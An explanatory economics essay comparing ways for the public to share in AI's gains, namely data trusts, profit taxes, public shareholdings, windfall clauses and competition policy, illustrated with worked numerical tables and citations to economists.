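The people whose writing, pictures and records train AI models are also suppliers. In a *data cooperative*, they pool the rights to their data and bargain as a group. In a *data trust*, trustees manage those rights and must act in the contributors' interests. Neither has to own an AI company. Both work much like a wheat cooperative, which helps thousands of small farmers get a fair price from a few big buyers.

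Unlike farmers, who can refuse to sell their wheat, most writers can't take back what they have already put on the internet. A cooperative of people who post online would have little to bargain with unless the law required AI companies to ask permission. Its members would also struggle to agree on how to divide the money, since some would have contributed novels and others a couple of restaurant reviews.

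People have more bargaining power over data that isn't online. Suppose 50,000 patients with a rare disease put their medical records in a trust, and a company wants to use them to train a diagnostic model. The trustees could ask for $10 million, or $200 per patient. They could instead accept less money in return for shares in the product and a promise that hospitals in poor countries could use it cheaply. The trustees could bargain well because the patients have similar interests and the company can't easily get the records elsewhere.

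The Collective Intelligence Project proposes dividing AI into parts with different owners, somewhat as volunteers and companies share work on the free operating system Linux. The patients' trust could own the records, a group of hospitals could own the diagnostic model, and both could rent computers from an ordinary company. The hospitals might need $20 million instead of $20 billion, especially if they started from a free model. They would still depend on larger companies for chips and perhaps for the next free model, but the patients could refuse to supply new records if anyone broke the agreement.

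## When is owning shares better than taxing profits?

Foundations, cooperatives and public funds try to spread AI's gains by changing who owns the companies. A government that taxes profits gets part of those gains without owning anything. The US government takes 21% of a company's taxable profit, and the rest belongs to shareholders. If a company earns $100 and pays the full rate, a 5% stake is a claim on 5% of the remaining $79, or $3.95. Giving the public 5% of the shares would therefore bring in about as much as raising the tax rate from 21% to 25%. When Congress cut the rate from 35% to 21% in 2017, it gave up $14 of every $100 in taxable profit, about what a 17.7% stake would bring in today.

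### How a tax can work like a silent share

Under the right rules, a profit tax gives the state exactly what a non-voting share would. In *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking*, Domar and Musgrave (1944) argued that a tax discourages risky investment if the state takes part of the gains and ignores the losses, but that the state shares the risk if it also refunds the same fraction of any loss. The economist E. Cary Brown later extended the argument to the money invested. As Morrow explains in *Government as Investor* (2017), a company that can immediately deduct the whole cost of an investment saves tax equal to the tax rate times that cost, so the state has in effect paid for its share.

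Suppose Tern builds a $100 million data center that lasts one year, and the tax rate is 20%. Tern deducts the cost at once, which saves it $20 million in tax, so in effect Tern puts in $80 million and the state puts in $20 million. In a good year the data center brings in $150 million and Tern pays $30 million in tax. In a bad year it brings in $60 million and Tern pays $12 million. If the state had instead paid $20 million for a 20% silent share, it would have received the same amounts.

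The table adds three other ways for the state to take a fifth. It assumes that good and bad years are equally likely, and ignores interest.

| State's claim | State pays first | State's result, good year | State's result, bad year | State's average | Tern's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% tax, immediate deduction, refunds for losses | $20 million | +$10 million | −$8 million | +$1 million | +$4 million |
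| 20% silent share, bought at cost | $20 million | +$10 million | −$8 million | +$1 million | +$4 million |
| 20% silent share, bought at its expected value | $21 million | +$9 million | −$9 million | $0 | +$5 million |
| 20% silent share, free | $0 | +$30 million | +$12 million | +$21 million | −$16 million |
| 20% tax on profit, no refund for losses | $0 | +$10 million | $0 | +$5 million | $0 |

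On average the data center earns $5 million more than it costs. The tax with refunds takes a fifth of that. A fund that pays the market price takes none of it, because the sellers charge for the profit they expect. A government that buys Anthropic shares on the stock exchange is in roughly this position. It might still do well, but only as a reward for bearing risk or because the market was too pessimistic. A free share brings in the most, but if Tern knew it had to give one away for every new data center, it wouldn't build any. The tax without refunds takes the whole expected gain, which is the problem Domar and Musgrave described.

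Auerbach (2018), in *Tax Equivalences and their Implications*, states the general rule. If an investment produces a cash flow *Y*ᵢ at each date *i*, with costs counted as negative, the company keeps

(1 − *t*) × *Y*ᵢ,

where *t* is the tax rate. An investment that was just worth making stays just worth making at any tax rate below 100%. The state collects, on balance, only from investments that earn more than investors needed in order to go ahead. Economists call this excess a *rent*, and Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend taxing it heavily because doing so doesn't discourage investment. They add that it is hard to tell a rent from a lucky result. Tern's $50 million profit in a good year is partly payment for the chance of losing $40 million.

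American law meets about half of these conditions. Companies can deduct the cost of chips and other equipment immediately, but they have to spread the cost of most buildings over decades. They get no refund for a loss and can only carry it forward, without interest, to offset up to 80% of taxable income in later years. Alphabet can deduct new chips from its search profits right away, so the state is already something like its silent partner. A startup with no profits has to wait for the tax saving. If Tern couldn't use its $20 million tax saving for ten years, and money could earn 8% a year elsewhere, the saving would be worth about $9.3 million today.

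Refunds would fix this, but the government would have to send very large checks to AI companies in bad years, and some companies would invent losses. Paying interest on unused losses would be easier to defend, though it wouldn't help a company that failed before it made a profit.

Public ownership would "socialize the downside", as the International Center for Law & Economics warns in *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table*, but so does any tax that treats companies fairly. The US government is already heavily exposed to the stock market through its taxes. In *How Much Equity Does the Government Hold?*, Auerbach (2004) measured how federal revenue from all taxes moves with share prices. His central estimate, which had a large margin of error, was that the government's tax claims are more sensitive to the market than a holding of every share would be.

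### Profits that move abroad

Suppose Tern earns $1 billion, but reports $900 million of it through a subsidiary that owns its models in a country with no profit tax. A 20% tax on profits reported at home raises $20 million. Because the parent company owns the subsidiary, a 20% stake in the parent is a claim on $196 million, which is 20% of the $980 million left after that tax. Shifting profits like this is common. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that in 2015 multinational companies shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens.

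Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), has proposed replacing the profit tax with shares for this reason. In the version that CEPR sent to the Senate's banking committee, companies would give the government non-voting shares equal to 25% of their common stock. Baker points out that managers could then cheat the government only by cheating their other shareholders too, which is the same advantage that shares have over a windfall clause. Bearer-Friend and Polcz make a similar argument in *Sharing the Algorithm*, which proposed the one-time tax paid in shares that inspired Sanders's bill.

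Moving its head office abroad wouldn't do much to help a company escape the government's claim on its profits. When the drugmaker Pfizer was planning to become an Irish company, CEPR (2016) noted that under Baker's plan the buyer would have had to pay the government the same price for its shares as it paid everyone else. But Baker would also accept a voluntary version, in which each company could choose between paying the tax and giving up the shares. That seems a mistake, because the companies best at avoiding tax would choose the tax.

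Governments can also repair the tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals, wherever they report their profits. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American companies from the main parts of the deal, on the grounds that the United States has minimum taxes of its own. Governments outside the United States have therefore lost a way to tax the leading AI companies, which strengthens their case for owning shares.

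Shares also give the public a claim only on the company that issued them. If Tern's founders leave and start a second company, the public's shares don't cover the new one, but a profit tax applies to both.

### Gains that come before profits

Anthropic is worth about $1.2 trillion but made an operating loss in its latest quarter. A tax on its profits has raised little so far, whereas a fund that owned 5% of the company could in principle sell its shares for $60 billion. If the share price correctly reflects future profits after tax, and Anthropic ends up paying the full 21%, its future tax payments are worth roughly $320 billion today, though the government can't sell its claim to them. A fund that sells early does better than the tax collector if the market has been too optimistic, and worse if Anthropic grows faster than investors expect.

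Unlike a tax claim, a fund that keeps selling shares also shrinks unless the government keeps collecting new ones. In an example from Reboot, a company with 20 billion shares issues 300 million new ones, or 1.5%, to the government in a year. This is easier than a tax on wealth because nobody has to work out what the company is worth. If the company issued 1.5% more shares to the government every year and the government sold none, the government would own about 26% after 20 years. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, objects that it would be strange to collect shares in years without profits, and that private owners could end up with almost nothing. A legal limit on the government's total stake would answer the second objection.

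A new tax would also apply to data centers that companies have already built. Auerbach explains that a tax like the one in the table's first row would take a fifth of what these data centers earn, although the state never helped to pay for them. For them, the tax works like the free share. It can't discourage construction that has already happened, so Korinek and Lockwood find a one-time surprise levy efficient in theory. They consider it impractical because investors would fear another surprise and build less.

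### Control, and what a later government could undo

Neither a tax nor a non-voting share lets the public stop a dangerous model. Avi-Yonah thinks control is the best reason to own part of an AI company, and he wants the government to hold a golden share like the one it has in U.S. Steel. Baker instead wants a claim on profits that leaves companies in control of their own decisions.

Even a silent share can affect regulation. In Gans's theoretical paper *Equity as Tribute* (2026), a government that can threaten a company with harsher rules uses the threat to get shares as cheaply as the law permits, so the company's consent doesn't show that its owners gained. Gans would limit the size of such stakes rather than ban them, because a government that owns some shares will give fair weight to shareholders it would otherwise neglect. He would also make the government pay what the shares would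 be worth if it owned none. Paying that price prevents extortion but also removes most of the public's extra gain, as in the third row of the table. A profit tax is harder to use against one company, because the same rate normally applies to all.

RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* argues that payments funded by taxes last only as long as they are politically convenient, while people can't easily lose an ownership stake. The 2017 tax cut supports the claim about taxes, but how secure a stake is depends on who holds the shares. A later government could sell a public fund's whole portfolio and spend the money in a year. Shares that belong to individuals or to an independent charity are much safer, because the government would have to take them from their owners. An article in GeekWire argues that public stakes should expire after 10 or 15 years, so that the government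 doesn't stay a shareholder in companies it regulates, but acknowledges that Congress could extend the deadline.

The same article predicts that other governments will copy an American stake by taking shares in their own AI companies. That wouldn't help a country that has no AI companies. Such a country can't tax most of an American developer's profits, but it can tax the developer's sales to its residents. Kenya's 16% value-added tax, for example, raises $3.20 on a $20 AI subscription, though Kenyans would probably pay much of that through higher prices. Kenya could get a claim on the profits it can't tax by buying shares on the stock exchange, but it would have to pay the full market price.

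### How much of AI's gain will be profit?

Taxing AI companies and owning shares in them can both capture only the part of AI's benefit that the companies keep. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American innovators after the Second World War kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations as profit above a normal return on investment. They captured about 7% at first, but competition reduced that share. At 2.2%, a company whose tool saves a user $200 of work would keep $4.40 as profit above a normal return.

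Nordhaus also found that the technology share prices of the late 1990s could be justified if the new companies kept 90% of the gains they created. That would have added about $6 trillion to their value, close to the actual rise from 1995 to 2000, shortly before prices collapsed. Investors correctly expected the internet to be enormously useful but overestimated how much of its value the companies' owners would keep.

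Let *c* be the fraction of AI's gains that its makers keep and *f* the fraction of their profits that goes to the public, through taxes or shares. Everyone else then gets

1 − *c*(1 − *f*).

| AI companies keep | Public takes none of their profit | Public takes 20% | Public takes 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2% of the gains | 97.8% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 76% | 85% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% | 60% |

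Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep, on average, 2.2% of the value their innovations create. If that average holds for AI, a 50% public stake in the companies would add only 1.1 percentage points to what everyone else receives. Preventing the companies from raising their portion to 30% would be worth 25 times as much. But AI companies may keep more than the average, because most innovations are cheap to copy, while few companies can afford the data centers that a leading AI model needs.

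So far, competition has pushed prices down very quickly. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, the price of using a model about as capable as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Customers still pay well for the newest models, as Anthropic's twelvefold growth in quarterly revenue shows, but the company isn't keeping much of that money yet. Without its $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion on $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 8%. Nvidia, which has fewer serious rivals, made a net profit of $72.9 billion on $130.5 billion of revenue in its financial year to January 2025, a margin of 56%.

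Governments that tax profits don't have to guess which companies will gain most, as the economics column *Free Exchange* points out. A public fund that had owned only AI developers, for example, would have missed most of Nvidia's profit, which a general profit tax covered. But the column also suggests that shares might do more to win over workers who lose their jobs.

### Workers and the companies that use AI

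"Everyone else" in the table includes some very rich people. Suppose a translation agency replaces a translator who earned $60,000 a year with a model that costs $1,000 a year. The developer receives the $1,000. The other $59,000 goes to the agency's customers if agencies compete on price, and to the agency's owners if they don't. The translator loses her salary in either case. Even if the public owned the whole developer, the $1,000 would do little for her. A tax on all companies' profits could also apply to the agency's gain.

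Workers' share of the whole economy's income is therefore worth watching. In the third quarter of 2025, labor received 53.8% of the output of American businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began keeping records in 1947. Most of the decline happened before chatbots existed, so AI can't be the main cause. But each further percentage point of decline would move more than $200 billion a year from workers to owners. By comparison, a fund that owned 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate would pay out $28 billion a year at a 4% payout rate.

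A falling labor share also reduces government revenue, which relies heavily on wage taxes. Korinek and Lockwood think governments should then mainly tax spending. A steady 25% tax added to prices works like a 20% tax on both wages and existing wealth, and it eventually reaches AI fortunes no matter where the companies reported their profits. In their model, the government divides the revenue equally among everyone, so poorer people gain overall. But a founder who spends little pays little of this tax and keeps his shares and votes.

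They also see public shareholding as insurance against AI replacing most workers. A profit tax provides some of the same insurance, but less of it while effective tax rates on capital are low.

### When would taxes be enough?

The case for relying on taxes is that if several developers keep competing, prices will fall and users will get most of the gains. Ordinary taxes can then pay for help to people who lose their jobs. Governments would mainly need to protect competition, for example by blocking mergers between leading developers and stopping cloud companies from favoring their own models. They could do all this without owning shares in the companies they regulate.

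The case against relying on taxes is stronger if one or two companies dominate AI. Seger and colleagues report a concern that taxes may not be enough if a few AI labs collect monopoly profits. On $3 trillion of yearly profit, a 21% tax raises $630 billion and leaves the owners $2.37 trillion, some of which they could spend opposing a higher rate. A windfall clause or a stake the public already owned would not need a new vote at that point.

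Avi-Yonah suggests regulating AI companies as public utilities, an older remedy for monopoly. In the early twentieth century, American governments controlled prices for railroads and electricity, and later for ordinary goods such as ice and milk. Price controls would pass the gains directly to users, but regulators would have to set a fair price for a product that changes every few months. Lower prices also wouldn't replace the salary of a translator who lost work to AI.

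| What to watch | Favors taxes and competition policy | Favors owning shares as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' profits after paying for computers | Ordinary, even as sales grow | Very high for several years |
| Cheaper rivals | Match the best models within months | Fall further behind |
| Where AI companies report profits | Where their staff and customers are | Increasingly in low-tax countries |
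| Legislatures | Raise taxes when profits jump | Try and repeatedly fail |
| Income that workers lose | Goes to customers, or to profits in many industries | Goes mostly to a few AI companies |

The first two rows currently favor taxes, at least for developers, and the third somewhat favors shares. But a government that waits for clear evidence of monopoly before buying shares will pay a price that already includes the monopoly profits. It can wait until the profits appear to raise a tax, unless the companies have become too powerful to tax by then.
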